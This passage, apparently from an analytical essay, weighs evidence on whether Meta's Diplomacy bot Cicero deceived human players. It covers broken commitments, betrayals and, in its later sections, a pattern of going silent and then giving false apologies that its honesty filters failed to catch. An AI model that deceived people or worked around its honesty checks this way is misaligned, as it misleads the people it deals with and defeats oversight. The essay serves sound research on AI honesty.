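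These examples also can't show how often Cicero misled people. Park and colleagues write of "numerous examples" and a "clear pattern" but give no count, and they don't compare Cicero with the people in the same games. The 2024 comparison is the best available evidence on that question, and it suggests Cicero was no worse than human players. Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often per message as people broke them to each other, and about as often per game. But the program used to produce those figures detects only broken promises about specific moves. It might have counted the North Sea promise, but it would have missed the claim about a girlfriend and probably the pact with Russia, which named no particular move.

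There is less evidence about whether Cicero was good at misleading people. To measure this directly, researchers would have to know how often people believed its false statements and acted on them. The 2024 study has only related figures. People followed Cicero's suggestions about half as often as each other's and suspected its messages of being lies twice as often, so it doesn't seem to have been a master of deception.

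But those players knew a bot was in the game, unlike the people in the 2022 league. The study's measure of persuasion also misses promises that work by keeping someone from acting, as Cicero's promise to England may have done.

### Whether deception won games

A single betrayal can decide a game, so a low rate of broken promises doesn't by itself show that deception was unimportant. Cicero sent about 130 messages per league game. If it broke commitments there at the 0.76% rate that Wongkamjan and colleagues found in its messages to people, it broke about one per game. *We need to talk about Cicero* quotes Siobhan Nolen, president of the North American Diplomacy Federation, as saying that top players "pick their moments to be ruthless".

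The league's scoring rule shows how much one such moment could be worth. In the invented game used earlier to explain the rule, France finished with eight centers, England with five, and France's share of the score was 23.0%. Suppose that France had promised England peace, taken two of its centers and kept them to the end. France would have finished with ten centers, England with three, and France's share would have been

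$$\frac{10^2}{12^2 + 10^2 + 6^2 + 3^2 + 3^2} = \frac{100}{298} \approx 33.6\%$$

The 10.5-point gain is almost as large as Cicero's average lead of 11.5 points over an equal share in the league.

People can also profit from betrayal, though, and in 2024 they broke about as many commitments per game as Cicero did. Betrayal could explain Cicero's lead only if Cicero gained more from each broken commitment. That is possible, because Cicero usually departs from an agreement when its planning engine finds a better move, while a person might do so out of anger or by mistake. But choosing the right turn to attack an ally is a matter of tactics. The attack may succeed because the ally believed a false message, or because the ally had already sent its armies elsewhere.

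Diplodocus, Meta's bot for silent games, scored about as well as Cicero and could exploit people's trust without writing anything. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes a strong player who commented on Diplodocus's games in a video and said that "player after player" had aligned themselves with it and been destroyed.

*We need to talk about Cicero* argues in the opposite direction: since Cicero won so much, its mixture of honesty and deception must have been close to the best one for anonymous online games. That doesn't follow, because a player with much better tactics can win while negotiating badly, and the 2024 results suggest that Cicero did. Its human opponents admitted to hundreds of lies and still lost most of the games.

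The developers report that Cicero improved when it lied less, which also counts against the idea that lying won games. They published no scores for the more deceptive versions, so it isn't clear how large the improvement was or how much of it came from honesty. A filter that removes lies may also remove other bad messages.

The North Sea game can't settle the question either. Park and colleagues write that repeated deception helped Cicero win it, and it may have, but they chose a single game that Cicero won by a wide margin. A better test would be whether Cicero scored higher in the league games where it broke more promises, after allowing for how well it was already doing when it broke them.

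### Going silent and apologizing later

The strongest evidence that Cicero misled people effectively is Markus Zijlstra's account in Dharna and colleagues. He describes Cicero going silent before a move the player wouldn't like, then apologizing, saying that it hadn't seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra recalls that the excuse "worked surprisingly well". It often left Cicero with an ally who was still cooperating and a much better position than if it had done what the player wanted.

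If the message had arrived during the turn, both parts of the apology were false, because Cicero had already taken the message into account and kept its unwelcome orders. Cicero's claim that it would have changed the orders may have mattered more to the player, because it implied that the alliance was intact.

Cicero's filters help explain the silence. Suppose that Cicero is about to attack Austria, and Austria has just suggested working together. Each obvious reply runs into a problem:

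- If Cicero promises peace, the message makes its planned attack seem less likely, so the filter for contradictions tends to remove it.
- If Cicero reveals the attack, Austria can defend against it, so the score filter is likely to remove the message.
- If Cicero just writes "ok", it breaks a rule against messages of fewer than 20 characters. The rule applies to the first message Cicero sends a player in a turn, and to any message that follows another short one.

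Zijlstra remembers the score filter as rejecting every candidate. The published version always leaves some, so the nonsense filters may have rejected many of the rest. Bakhtin and colleagues note that people rarely announce hostile plans honestly, so the language model had few good examples to learn from and may have written such messages badly. The model that decides when to write could also have contributed, especially after an ally had rejected Cicero's plan, because it learned from people, who often ignore proposals they don't like.

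By the next turn the attack is over, and Austria's help may be useful to Cicero again. Cicero's language model now has an unanswered message and an unfriendly move as input, and a person in that situation would often apologize. The filters are unlikely to stop an apology with a false excuse, because they compare messages with Cicero's orders for the current turn, and the excuse is about the previous one. The apology also makes Austria less likely to retaliate, so it should do well on the score filter.

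Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, warned in 2022 that "honesty is a system-level property, not a part-level property". Zijlstra's account fits this warning. One filter blocks lies about the current plan and another blocks damaging truths. Together they can keep Cicero silent, and Cicero then gives a false excuse for the silence later. Gwern also suspected that Cicero might learn during training which honest statements would later lead to profitable betrayals, but this seems unlikely because Cicero's value function learned from games without messages.

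The 2024 study would probably have missed this. Its program checked promised moves, and neither the silence nor the apology contained one. A player who believed the apology would also have marked it as true.

Zijlstra's account deserves some weight because he knew the game and the system well and had no obvious reason to make a project he worked on look less honest. It also fits most of the published design. But it is one person's recollection, published almost four years after the league in a collection of surprising stories about AI. He gives no counts and doesn't say whether his examples came from the league or from earlier test games. The account is good evidence that Cicero made false excuses and that people sometimes believed them. It can't show whether Cicero did this more than people do, particularly if it learned the excuse from them, or how many centers Cicero gained from it.

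Whether Cicero intended to deceive anyone depends on what counts as an intention in such a system, and none of these results settles that.

Researchers could use the existing league transcripts to find out how common the excuse was. They could search for apologies that follow an unanswered message, check whether the player kept cooperating afterward, and count how often the human players in the same games made the same excuse.
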